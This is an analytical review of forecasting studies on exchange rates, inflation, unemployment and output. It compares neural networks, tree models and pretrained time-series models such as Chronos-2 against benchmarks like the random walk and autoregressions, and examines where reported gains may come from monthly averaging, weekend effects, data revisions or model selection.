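Many exchange-rate papers still don't compare their models with a forecast that repeats the last observed value. *Enhancing Exchange Rate Forecasting with Explainable Deep Learning Models* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared nine neural networks on the yuan-dollar rate, with inputs such as trade figures, US consumer prices and other exchange rates. The best network, TSMixer, had a mean absolute error of 0.032 when forecasting 16 days, 0.045 for 32 days and 0.063 for 64 days.

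The missing benchmark makes these figures hard to interpret, but the rate at which the errors grow with the forecast horizon is informative. On a random walk, a last-value forecast with an error of 0.032 at 16 days would have errors of 0.045 at 32 days and 0.064 at 64. TSMixer's errors grew at almost exactly this rate, as they would if it had learned to do little more than repeat the last value. The worst networks had errors two to four times as large at 64 days, so the study may mainly have measured how much each network's forecasts differed from the last value. Meng and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation, which normally lets a model train on some data from after the period it forecasts.

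Andreoletti tested PatchTST, a Transformer that reads the past in short segments, on euro-dollar exchange rates recorded every 30 seconds between the end of 2020 and July 2025. Each trading day provided one example, with 451 past values as input and 30 later values to forecast. Andreoletti trained PatchTST on 811 days and compared it on about 233 later days with the single-coefficient model described above, whose forecasts are almost the same as the last observed value.

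PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times that of the simple model, so its root mean squared error was about 31% higher. It did worse on more than nine days in ten (Andreoletti reports 92% in one place and 94% in another). We would expect 50% if the two models were equally good, so a few unusual days cannot explain the result.

It is less clear whether the experiment shows that more data would not help. PatchTST has many weights and had only 811 training examples, so it could have done much better with more, though the theory implies that it would only have moved closer to the flat forecast. Andreoletti reports that larger versions of the model did even worse in preliminary tests. The experiment covers one network and one currency pair.

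**Intraday US and Canadian dollars.** *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik, 2026) tests whether news about central banks helps forecast the exchange rate. It uses two years of hourly rates up to June 2026 and 927 articles, which a language model sorted by whether they pointed to higher or lower interest rates. The study used three tree-based methods, including LightGBM, and no neural network.

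No model beat the last observed value at any horizon. The best model's root mean squared error was 8.4 times that of the last value at one hour ahead, 5.4 times at three hours, 3.6 times at eight and 2.6 times at 24. Its R², the share of the variation in the rate that the forecasts explain, was 0.915 at one hour, which is high but below the last value's 0.9988. Almost any forecast close to the recent level will have a high R² on a series that moves slowly.

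These gaps are too large to come only from chance patterns in the training data. The models predicted the rate itself instead of its change, and a tree can only return averages of past outcomes, so its forecasts are less precise than the last value. If the trees had predicted changes, a model that found nothing useful would have forecast a rate close to the last value. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the news contains useful information about the level of the rate.

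Kodeih and colleagues had better results predicting direction. In 63% to 67% of cases, their models correctly predicted whether the rate would rise, which was more often than a forecast that always chose the more common outcome. But they filled the hours when the market was closed with the last available rate and counted an unchanged rate as "no rise", so a forecaster can predict the outcome for those hours from the calendar.

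The currency market closes for about 48 hours each weekend. Suppose a forecaster predicts "no rise" whenever the whole forecast period falls within the closure, and "rise" at all other times. The share of rises that Kodeih and colleagues report for each horizon is enough to estimate how often this rule would have been right:

| Hours ahead | Always the commoner outcome | Best model | Weekend rule (estimate) |
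|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 66.1% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| 24 | 51.1% | 63.2% | 65.4% |

The rule uses no news and no past rates, and it does about as well as the models. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that the rate never moved while the market was closed and that the test period covered whole weeks. But most of the models' apparent skill could have come from recognising weekends, for example from low recent volatility. Testing the models only on hours when the market was open would show whether it did.

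**Monthly US and Canadian dollars.** Agyekum and colleagues forecast the US-Canadian dollar exchange rate one month ahead. They averaged daily rates into 113 monthly values from January 2017 to May 2026 and tested on the last 18, refitting the machine-learning models each month. The inputs were past rates and summaries of them, such as averages over the last three, six and twelve months.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Relative to the last value |
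|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.0158 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 1.25 |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 1.28 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | 1.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | 1.44 |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.0308 | 1.95 |

All the tree ensembles did worse than the last value. Linear regression's root mean squared error was 25% larger than the last value's, yet Agyekum and colleagues conclude that it did significantly better, with a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 3.06. They define the statistic so that a positive value means a smaller average squared error than the last value's, which means it would have to be negative given the errors in their table. The reported improvement is therefore probably a mistake in the calculation or its sign, and 18 months would be a short test in any case.

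### Why monthly averages look predictable

A regression can beat the last value on monthly averages without any ability to predict the exchange rate itself. Suppose a rate stays at 1.00, jumps to 1.10 in the middle of March and stays there. The average is 1.00 for February, 1.05 for March and 1.10 for April. The averages rise twice, by 0.05 each time, although the rate moved only once. A forecaster who saw the rise from February to March could correctly predict the rise from March to April.

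Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, analysed this effect for averages of a random walk. The formula follows from counting shocks. If each month has m trading days, the change from one monthly average to the next is a weighted sum of 2m − 1 daily shocks. The weights rise from 1/m to 1 and then fall back to 1/m. The next change has the same pattern m days later, so neighbouring changes share m − 1 shocks. Adding up the products of the shared weights and dividing by the variance of a change gives

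correlation = (m² − 1) / (2 × (2m² + 1))

With 21 trading days, the correlation is 0.249, and it approaches 0.25 as m grows. Changes two or more months apart share no shocks and are uncorrelated.

The best forecast of the next average from past averages is the last average plus about 27% of the latest change, with small corrections for earlier changes. Its expected squared error is 6.7% lower than that of the last average alone, and its root mean squared error is 3.4% lower. A linear regression or a neural network with a few lags can learn this pattern, and the gain would count as beating the random walk even though changes in the daily rate are unpredictable.

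The appropriate benchmark for next month's average exchange rate is the last daily rate of the current month. If daily rates follow a random walk and a month has 21 trading days, this benchmark's expected squared error is 46% lower than that of the last monthly average, and its root mean squared error is 27% lower. A model that uses daily data can therefore beat the last monthly average by a wide margin without any forecasting skill. A teaching page from San José State University recommends avoiding the problem by using the value at a fixed point in each period, such as its end. Agyekum and colleagues themselves cite 2024 work by MacCarthy and Snudden on period-average exchange rates, and warn that apparent predictability may change when the benchmark uses the right data.

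Averaging could have given the linear regression a small win in the study of monthly US and Canadian dollars, but the other figures do not fit that explanation. The regression had about 14 independent coefficients and at first only 83 usable months of training data. If each coefficient adds roughly 1/T of the noise variance, where T is the number of training months, estimating them adds about 17% to the squared error, more than twice the 6.7% reduction that averaging offers. The study's test of the random walk's residuals also implies a correlation between neighbouring changes of only about 0.1 in absolute value, not the 0.25 expected from averaging, so the regression had little of that pattern to exploit. A regression with a single lagged change would have been a better way to look for it.

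The same problem affects other economic data. Monthly interest rates and exchange rates in public databases are often averages of daily figures, and a researcher who downloads them may not realize this.

### Evidence that exchange rates are predictable

The best case for predictability concerns long horizons. Exchange rates seem to return slowly towards the level at which goods cost about the same in different countries. A common estimate is that half of any gap disappears in three to five years. Suppose the half-life is four years and the exchange rate does all the adjusting. If ρ is the share of the gap that remains after one month, the best forecast's squared error relative to the last value's is

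ratio = (1 + ρ^h) / 2

With a four-year half-life, ρ is 0.986, and the best possible reduction in squared error is 0.7% one month ahead, 8% a year ahead and 25% four years ahead. This would explain why researchers find no gain one month ahead but sometimes find one several years ahead. A model with the right economics could still fail to beat the last observed value at short horizons, because estimating even a few coefficients adds more than 0.7% to the squared error.

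Engel and West argued in 2005 that in standard models, the exchange rate depends mostly on what people expect about the distant future. If the economic variables behind it change persistently, the models imply that it should move almost like a random walk. The models' failure to forecast better than the last observed value is therefore weak evidence against them.

Long horizons are difficult because they provide few independent observations. The major currencies have floated for 53 years, or only 13 separate four-year periods. Even the adjustment speed is hard to measure. With 645 monthly observations, least squares underestimates ρ by about 0.006 on average, which shortens the estimated half-life from 48 months to about 34.

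Economists have tried to overcome this by estimating one set of coefficients for a panel of currencies, as global models do. Engel, Mark and West found in 2007 that models with pooled coefficients often beat the random walk at forecasting four years ahead. But rates against the dollar move together, so 20 currencies whose forecast errors have an average correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

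Agyekum and colleagues also cite Engel and Wu (2024), who argue that models of the dollar have done better in this century when they add measures of global risk and liquidity to the usual monetary variables. Earlier models may therefore have failed because they lacked important variables, although the relationships between variables may also have changed over time.

The most encouraging machine-learning result they describe comes from Lin, Liu and Vincent (2025), who forecast major currencies with tree models constrained by economic theory. Each constraint allows the forecast to move in only one direction as a given variable rises, whatever the pattern in the training data. The constrained models were more accurate than unconstrained ones and produced useful investment returns. In terms of the excess-error formula, this is probably because a roughly correct constraint reduces E[d²] by preventing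 the model from fitting many chance patterns, while leaving most of the real signal in place.

Other recent work in the same review is more cautious. Kılıç (2025) found that nonlinear models improved on the random walk only in particular cases and that the gains were fragile. Aysun and Guldi (2026) reached a similar conclusion about machine learning after testing it with rolling forecasts and several robustness checks. Together, these studies favour small models with strong assumptions, long horizons and many currencies over large, flexible networks trained on one currency's daily history.

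In exchange rates, volatile days tend to follow volatile days, so a model can forecast how far a rate is likely to move even when it cannot forecast the direction. Andreoletti suggests that networks which forecast the whole distribution of future values, such as DeepAR, could therefore still be useful for financial series. A bank could use such a forecast to estimate its possible losses. The tests above measured only the accuracy of point forecasts, so they do not cover this use.

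### The M6 competition

M6 tested financial forecasting on live markets, so entrants could not have seen the answers. From 2022 to 2023, Makridakis's group asked teams to forecast 100 assets (the shares of 50 large American companies, and 50 exchange-traded funds) over twelve consecutive four-week periods. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth and so on, rather than a price forecast. They also chose a portfolio.

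The forecasting benchmark was an uninformed forecast that gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. About 23% of the 163 teams in the final ranking beat it. In the investment part, about 29% beat a portfolio that held equal amounts of all the assets.

The arithmetic of the random walk also applies to M6, which scored forecasts with a squared-error measure. If nobody could predict the rankings, the 20% benchmark would score 0.16 on average, where lower is better, and any other forecast would score 0.16 plus the average square of its departures from the benchmark. A team that gave an asset chances of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% would expect a score of 0.173, about 8% worse. Most teams without skill should therefore lose to the benchmark, but over only twelve periods a few should beat it by luck. The 23% success rate doesn't show that all the successful teams had skill, or that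 none did.

Filip Staněk, who had the best combined result in forecasting and investing, came fourth in forecasting with a neural network trained on many assets. A network can therefore do well on such data when it learns from many series and makes cautious forecasts. His investment result is weaker evidence about forecasting, because he made his portfolio more or less similar to the other teams' depending on his current rank. As in M5, the ranking rewarded tactics as well as accurate forecasts.

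## Inflation, output and employment: neural networks trained on macroeconomic data

Inflation, output and employment are easier to forecast than exchange rates. Traders cannot remove a predictable rise in unemployment by trading on it, as they can with a predictable move in a currency. Recessions also usually last for months, and more than a hundred other monthly indicators may contain early signs of a change. A network that loses to a simple model on these series may therefore have failed to learn a real pattern. Most of the studies below train on decades of US data and forecast one variable at a time.

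### US inflation with 508 predictors

Simple forecasts of inflation are hard to beat. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed that repeating the past year's inflation rate predicted the next year's about as well as models that relate inflation to unemployment. James Stock and Mark Watson proposed another benchmark in 2007, which splits inflation π into a trend τ and noise η:

π(t) = τ(t) + η(t)

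τ(t) = τ(t−1) + ε(t)

The variances of both shocks can change over time, so economists call it a stochastic volatility model. Its forecast at every horizon is the latest estimate of the trend. If the variances were constant, the model would give the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing, with a weight on the latest observation of

a = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

where q is the variance of ε divided by the variance of η. When q is 0.05, the weight is 0.20, and when q is 1, it is 0.62. The forecast therefore follows recent inflation closely when the trend is moving and changes little from month to month when it is stable.

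Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, tested whether machine learning with many predictors could beat such benchmarks. They took 122 monthly US indicators from FRED-MD, from January 1960 to December 2015, and added four common factors. Four lags of each indicator and factor, plus four lags of inflation, gave them 508 predictors over 672 months. They forecast consumer price inflation from 1990 to 2015.

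An ordinary regression with 508 coefficients has no unique solution when it is fitted to only the 360 months before 1990. A random forest avoids this problem. It grows hundreds of decision trees, each on a random sample of the months, and lets each split choose from only a random subset of the predictors. The forecast is the average of the trees' predictions.

The random forest was the most accurate method. It beat the last-value forecast, an autoregression, the stochastic volatility model, factor models, a Bayesian VAR, penalised regressions, boosted trees and a deep neural network. Machine learning lowered the mean squared error by up to 30%, a root mean squared error ratio of about 0.84. Part of that gain could come from a weak benchmark, since US inflation after 1990 kept returning to a stable level and the last value predicts such a series poorly. Medeiros and colleagues reply that the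 autoregression and the factor models should then have done just as well, and they did not.

They also tried to separate the effect of predictor choice from that of the forest's nonlinearity. One variant fitted an ordinary linear regression to the predictors the forest had chosen, and another fitted a forest to the predictors a penalised linear regression had chosen. Both variants beat the full forest one month ahead, so a linear model with well-chosen predictors was enough at short horizons. The full forest won at longer horizons.

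These models could also use data on the rest of the economy, whereas the networks that lost to statistical methods in the 2018 comparison on M3 used only each series' own past values.

The evidence from other countries is less one-sided. *What does machine learning say about the drivers of inflation?* (2022) reports strong random-forest forecasts in 20 advanced economies since 2000, even with a small standard set of indicators. But in Brazil, Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017) found that averaging many small linear regressions did best. In *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024) reproduced the original US result, then added more methods and data for Canada and Britain, and found that other methods were often more accurate than the forest. According to the summary in *Deep-π* (2026), the forest's advantage was smaller in Canada,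 where gradient-boosted trees did better.

### Where the gains come from

A random forest differs from a linear factor model in several ways, so better forecasts from the forest do not show which difference mattered. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) compares 46 models to isolate the effects of four ingredients: nonlinearity, regularisation (limits on a model's flexibility), the method of choosing settings, and the error that a model minimises during training.

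They used 134 monthly US series from 1960 to 2017 and forecast industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The forecasts covered 1980 to 2017, or 456 months, at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. For industrial production, prices and housing, the target was the average growth rate over the whole horizon:

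(1/h) × log(Y(T+h) / Y(T))

Average inflation over twelve months is easier to predict than inflation in one distant month. Suppose monthly inflation consists of independent noise with a variance of 1 and a slow component with a variance of 0.3 that stays constant within a year. The slow component accounts for 23% of the variance in a single month but 78% of the variance of a twelve-month average, because averaging reduces the variance of the noise to a twelfth. Studies that use different targets can therefore report very different accuracy for equally good models.

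The benchmark was an autoregression. The linear factor model adds a few common movements F, which the researchers extracted from all the indicators:

y(t+h) = c + ρ₁y(t) + ρ₂y(t−1) + … + β₁F(t) + β₂F(t−1) + … + e(t+h)

To measure the effect of nonlinearity, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues gave the same lags and factors to a random forest or to kernel ridge regression. The kernel method bases its forecast on how similar today's inputs z are to those of each past month i:

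F(h) = Σ αᵢ × exp(−|z − zᵢ|² / (2σ²))

A past month with identical inputs has a similarity of 1, and a month at a distance of 2σ has a similarity of 0.14. The method estimates the weights α with a penalty on complicated functions, and the forecaster chooses σ and the strength of the penalty.

The table shows error ratios against the autoregression over the whole test period. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level in a Diebold-Mariano test.

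| Target | Model | 1 month | 3 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | Linear factor model | 0.946 | 0.991 | 1.037 | 1.004 | 0.968 |
| | Random forest with factors | 0.953\* | 1.016 | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.890\* |
| | Kernel method, own past only | 0.947\* | 0.937\* | 0.936 | 0.910 | 0.959 |
| Unemployment rate | Linear factor model | 0.937\* | 0.893\* | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.875\* |
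| | Random forest with factors | 0.932\* | 0.897\* | 0.873\* | 0.854\* | 0.785\* |
| | Kernel method, own past only | 0.940\* | 0.910\* | 0.878\* | 0.869\* | 0.852\* |
| Consumer prices | Linear factor model | 0.960 | 0.973 | 1.024 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| | Random forest with factors | 0.936\* | 0.907\* | 0.854\* | 0.868\* | 0.909 |
| | Kernel method, own past only | 0.931\* | 0.888\* | 0.836\* | 0.827\* | 0.942 |

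One month ahead, the nonlinear models are about as accurate as the linear factor model. For unemployment, their advantage grows with the horizon, and the forest's error two years ahead is 21% lower than the autoregression's. For industrial production, the gains are smaller and mostly not significant. For consumer prices at 3, 9 and 12 months, the most accurate model is the kernel method that uses only past inflation. This is some evidence against the view that inflation forecasts improve mainly because machine learning can handle hundreds of predictors.

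Nonlinear models can also do badly at short horizons. For the interest-rate gap, which changes slowly, the kernel method with factors had an error about 35% larger than the autoregression's one month ahead, but about 15% smaller twelve months ahead.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured the effect of each of the four ingredients, in percentage points of out-of-sample R², by comparing models that differ only in that ingredient. Nonlinearity added up to 23 points and usually helped more at longer horizons. The usual alternatives to common factors, such as penalties that drop most predictors, did not improve on the factor model on average and lowered R² by up to 20 points in some cases.

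The method of choosing settings had a much smaller effect, about one point. One method fits the model on the first three-quarters of the training data and checks it on the last quarter. Another splits the training data into five parts and predicts each one from the other four. The five-part method was at least as good for most targets, and its advantage came mainly in recessions. A likely reason is that the last quarter of a training sample may contain no recession, so settings chosen to suit calm years are then used in a crisis.

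Changing the fourth ingredient, the measure of error that training minimises, mostly made forecasts worse. Support vector regression ignores errors below a threshold and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size instead of squaring them. It did worse than otherwise similar models that minimised squared errors, especially in recessions. When it forecast well, the improvement came from its nonlinearity.

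The main comparison contained no neural networks because choosing the number of layers, units, lags and factors again throughout the test period would have taken too much computation. In an additional test, feed-forward networks and boosted trees led to similar conclusions about nonlinearity.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, which used a large set of US indicators to forecast the whole distribution of outcomes, including the risk of high unemployment. Limiting the models' complexity through regularisation was essential, while nonlinearity improved accuracy only a little. The two studies are closer on regularisation than they seem, because the factor model is itself a strong form of it, reducing 134 series to a few. They do disagree about nonlinearity, possibly because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured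 point forecasts by squared error, which depends heavily on a few large misses.

### Recessions

Recessions account for many of those large misses. Officially dated recessions covered 56 of the 456 test months, or 12%. Those months made up about 54% of the autoregression's total squared error for industrial production twelve months ahead, 36% for unemployment and 27% for consumer prices.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report error ratios for recessions and for the whole period, so the ratio for the remaining months follows. If k is the share of the benchmark's squared error that comes from recessions, then

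(ratio outside recessions)² = [(overall ratio)² − k × (ratio in recessions)²] / (1 − k)

The next table applies this to the twelve-month forecasts.

| Target | Linear factor model, recessions | Outside (estimate) | Random forest, recessions | Outside (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Consumer prices | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

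For industrial production, the forest and the linear factor model both beat the autoregression in recessions and lost to it the rest of the time. A test on only the calm years from 1992 to 2000 would probably have made both look useless. Outside recessions, the forest lost by less than the factor model, which is consistent with Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' finding that nonlinearity helped even more in expansions than in recessions.

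For inflation, by contrast, the forest's gains came mostly outside recessions, and the linear factor model was much better during them. But Medeiros and colleagues found that their forest gained most in recessions and uncertain periods, particularly during and after the 2008 crisis. They forecast a different period with different methods, and each test contains only a few recessions, so neither pattern is well established.

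Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also estimated how the gain from nonlinearity varied with economic conditions. In models with many predictors, the gain averaged 13 points of R² and rose by about 35 points when a measure of macroeconomic uncertainty was one standard deviation above its mean. By the same estimates, nonlinear models would do worse than linear ones when uncertainty is one standard deviation below average and other conditions are normal. The gain was also larger when financial conditions were tight or house prices were falling. These estimates use 68,400 forecast errors, but the errors come from many models forecasting the same 456 months, which contained five recessions.

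One way to use this finding is to let a simple model's coefficients change with the state of the economy. *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020) does this by using trees to set the coefficients of a small linear regression. An ordinary forest predicts a simple average for each group of months, so its forecasts cannot go beyond the range of past outcomes, but the linear regression allows this. On monthly US inflation, versions based on an autoregression improved on the benchmark by 33% for average inflation over the next 12 months and 45% over the next 24.

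### Recurrent networks

Neural networks have been used in macroeconomic forecasting for longer than random forests. Emi Nakamura found in 2005 that neural networks forecast US inflation better than autoregressions at short horizons. Later studies have mostly used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks.

Almosova and Andresen (2023), in *Nonlinear inflation forecasting with recurrent neural networks*, trained an LSTM on monthly US consumer price inflation alone. They found it slightly more accurate than an autoregression, an ordinary neural network and a regime-switching model, but only as accurate as a seasonal ARIMA model, which adds terms for the same month of the previous year. The LSTM had probably learned the seasonal pattern that the plain autoregression lacked, and a classical model can represent that pattern with one or two coefficients.

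*Predicting Inflation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Paranhos, 2021) used LSTMs and feed-forward networks to forecast US inflation 1 to 24 months ahead from the FRED-MD indicators. The networks were competitive with the benchmarks but not outstanding. Their gains over an AR(1) were significant mainly at 24 months, and the test period, 2006 to 2019, contains only seven separate two-year periods. The LSTM did better when economic uncertainty was high, and the factors it extracted from the indicators moved closely with the business cycle.

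As on M3 and M4, the gains are small one month ahead and somewhat larger a year or two ahead. The training target explained part of this pattern on M3, but it can't explain the gains that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found, because they fitted both the linear and nonlinear models separately for each horizon. Their results suggest that relationships between economic variables matter more over a year or two, when a shock has had time to spread, and that some of these relationships are nonlinear.

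Networks have had more consistent success in nowcasting, the estimation of a quarter's output before the statistical agency publishes it. A nowcaster already has monthly figures on jobs, production and sales for part of the quarter, which leaves much less of the outcome unpredictable. Daniel Hopp reported in 2022 that an LSTM nowcast world trade more accurately than a dynamic factor model, the standard tool. He also compared 12 methods of nowcasting US GDP growth during the early 1980s recession, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The two most accurate were the LSTM and a Bayesian VAR, a linear model with a sensible prior.

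None of these studies uses DeepAR, N-BEATS or N-HiTS. They are designed for large collections of series, while a central bank usually forecasts one variable from many predictors. The closest evidence on these models comes from the macroeconomic part of M4.

### The pandemic and the inflation of 2021 and 2022

The US unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April. Monthly changes are typically about 0.2 percentage points, so for a model that expected no change, April counts as much in the mean squared error as about 2,700 ordinary months. No model could have predicted the size of the rise from monthly data up to March, so including April pushes every model's error ratio towards 1 and hides differences in the remaining months.

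The pandemic also affects training. A model that minimises squared errors will adjust its coefficients to reduce the error in April 2020, even if that makes its forecasts worse in normal months. Forecasters can drop the pandemic months or give them less weight, but they then have to decide how long the abnormal period lasted, and that choice affects the comparison between models.

The inflation that followed was a better test because it lasted longer. Naghi and colleagues extended the data of Medeiros and colleagues to October 2022 and found that the random forest did poorly in 2020–2022, while a stochastic volatility model and some gradient-boosting methods were more accurate. Judging by the formula for the weight a, the stochastic volatility model probably did well because the estimated variance of the trend's shocks rose once the trend began to move, so the forecasts followed recent inflation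 more closely. A forest predicts from past months with similar indicators, and the combination of reopening, supply shortages and very low interest rates had no close precedent after 1960.

Some neural networks appear to have done better. Stoneman and Duca (2024), in *Using deep (machine) learning to forecast US inflation in the COVID-19 era*, trained a recurrent network on 60 years of quarterly data, about 240 observations. Its forecasts of core inflation, which excludes food and energy, beat those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of US economists, and it projected a rise similar to the one that occurred. But the professionals made their forecasts in advance, while the researchers built the network after the surge. They would also have been less likely to publish a paper about a network that missed it.

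*Professional Forecasters vs. Shallow Neural Network Ensembles* describes a test during a period of falling inflation. The researchers trained ensembles of small recurrent networks on monthly US data from 1970 to December 2022, with one ensemble for each horizon up to 16 months, and tested them on data from January 2023 to May 2024. The networks beat conventional methods and projected that inflation would return to its target by May 2024, several months earlier than the professional forecasters expected.

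That projection looks too optimistic, at least on the usual twelve-month measure. Consumer prices in May 2024 were 3.3% higher than a year before, and the price index the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% target was up 2.6%. The test is also very short. If the last training month is December 2022, the 16-month forecasts can be compared with only one or two outcomes, and the whole period contains a single episode of falling inflation.

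### Data revisions, random starts and the choice of model

Most studies train and test on today's figures, which statistical agencies have often revised heavily. The first estimate of US GDP for the last quarter of 2008 showed a fall at an annual rate of 3.8%, and the current figure is more than 8%. A network that receives the revised number as an input for early 2009 has far more information about the crisis than any forecaster had at the time. This advantage is greatest in recessions, when revisions tend to be large and models with many predictors gain most. Agencies revise consumer price figures little after publication, but they do revise the output and employment series that help to predict them.

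Data vintages record the figures available on each forecast date, so using them keeps later revisions out of the test. Medeiros and colleagues repeated their test for 2001 to 2015 with vintages, and machine learning was still more accurate. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used one revised dataset, so some of their gains in recessions may not have been achievable in real time.

Neural networks have a source of error that linear regressions don't, because training from different random starting weights gives different forecasts. If these forecasts vary around their average with variance v, the expected squared error of a single network is v higher than that of an average of very many networks, and that of an average of N networks is only v/N higher. Suppose the standard deviation across starts is half the root mean squared error of the average of very many networks. A single network then has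 an error 12% higher than that average, while an average of ten networks comes within about 1% of it. This difference is larger than many of the gains in the first table. Paranhos averaged 1,400 random starts. The accuracy reported from a single run depends partly on luck, and reporting the best of several runs on the test data overstates the network's accuracy.

The same applies to comparing many models. Suppose 46 models are all exactly as accurate as the benchmark, and chance moves each measured error ratio independently by about 0.03. The best will have a measured ratio of about 0.93. Real models make similar forecasts, so the effect is smaller, but a researcher who picks the winner for each variable and horizon will still find gains that don't last. This is a good reason to trust Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' averages over many models more than the best ratio for any one target.

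## Forecasting models pretrained on other data

The networks in the previous section learned from only a few hundred months of economic data. Since 2023, companies such as Amazon, Google and Salesforce have released networks already trained on millions of other series, real or simulated. A forecaster gives one of these networks the history of a new series, and it returns a forecast without further training. Researchers call these networks pretrained forecasting models or time-series foundation models, and they call this use of them zero-shot forecasting.

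### Why pretraining helps with short series

An ordinary model uses a series both to estimate its coefficients and as the starting point for its forecast. A pretrained model's weights are already fixed, so it uses a short series only as input.

A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose a new series has grown by ȳ a month on average over T months, with monthly noise of variance σ². In a large collection of similar series, the true average growth rates vary around a common value m with variance v. The best linear forecast of next month's growth combines the two averages:

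F = w × ȳ + (1 − w) × m, with w = T / (T + σ²/v)

A forecaster who has only the new series predicts its average, ȳ, and the error in estimating that average adds σ²/T to the expected squared error. The combined forecast adds only σ²/(T + σ²/v). If σ²/v is 30, combining reduces the added error from 3.3% to 1.7% of the noise variance with 30 months of data. With 300 months, it reduces the added error from 0.33% to 0.30%, a negligible reduction.

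A network trained on many series of different lengths can learn a rule like this from examples, along with similar rules for trends, seasonal patterns and persistence. A Bayesian VAR also pulls its estimates towards a prior, but the economist chooses that prior, whereas a pretrained model's prior comes from its training data.

Pretraining reduces only the estimation error, so on a random walk a pretrained model can do no better than forecast the last value. Pretraining also makes forecasts worse when the new series has little in common with the training data, because it pulls the forecast towards patterns learned from that data.

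### Chronos-2 and German consumer prices

Amazon's Chronos-2 is among the most accurate pretrained models. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe a transformer with 120 million weights that produces a forecast in five steps:

1. It subtracts the series' historical mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that compresses large values. A value ten standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.0.
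2. It cuts the history into patches of 16 consecutive values, so 300 months become 19 patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
3. A time-attention layer updates each patch with a weighted average of the other patches in the same series. The weights depend on what the patches contain.
4. A group-attention layer does the same across series, combining the patches that cover the same period in all the series the forecaster has put in one group. The network alternates between the two kinds of layer.
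5. The final layer returns 21 quantiles for every future period, and the program reverses the scaling.

Chronos-2 links variables through group attention instead of the coefficients used in a VAR. It has no such coefficients to estimate because it learned during training to infer from the histories how the series in a group are related.

Amazon trained the model on about 50 million series made by mixing real series from collections on weather, electricity use, traffic, websites and computing, and from M4's monthly, weekly, daily and hourly data. It added 10 million simulated single series and 12 million simulated series that depend on one another, some immediately and some with a delay. All the examples of related series were simulated.

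Simulated training data mattered more than real data for an early version of Chronos-2. On a benchmark of 27 tasks with mostly short histories, the model trained on both had an average MASE 25.0% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. The reduction was 24.6% for a version trained only on simulated series and 23.3% for one trained only on real series. On a broader benchmark of 100 tasks, the reductions were 35.2%, 32.9% and 28.9%, respectively.

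Ansari and colleagues also tested Chronos-2 on German consumer prices, split into 110 product groups, with yearly forecast dates from 2021 to 2025. When it forecast each group separately, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a tuned version of Theta. When it forecast related products together, such as all foods and non-alcoholic drinks, it had lower errors than ARIMA and exponential smoothing on most products at 3 and 12 months ahead.

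Pretraining alone therefore only matched the classical models, and the improvement came from using related series. Ansari and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but this probably overstates the evidence because the 110 product groups went through the same surge and fall in inflation, so the test repeatedly covers one episode. They recommend checking Chronos-2 against statistical models on short monthly series and warn that grouping unrelated series can make forecasts worse.

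### Pretrained models on US monthly data

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026; first posted in 2024) is the broadest test on macroeconomic data. Despite its title, the models it tests are networks trained on numerical series. The paper forecasts 120 monthly US series from FRED-MD up to 12 months ahead, starting in 1985, and compares the errors up to December 2019 with those of an AR(1).

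The table shows each model's median error ratio across the 120 series and its one-month-ahead ratio on its worst series. Moirai is Salesforce's model, TimesFM is Google's, and TimeGPT is Nixtla's. The small local network has one layer, and the researchers fitted it to each series separately.

| Model | 1 month | 3 | 6 | 12 | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
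| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| Small local network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.910 |
| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.044 | 1.025 | 1.063 | 1.531 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 0.997 | 1.002 | 1.009 | 7.271 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| Moirai, first version | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 1.068 |
| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
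| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.101 |

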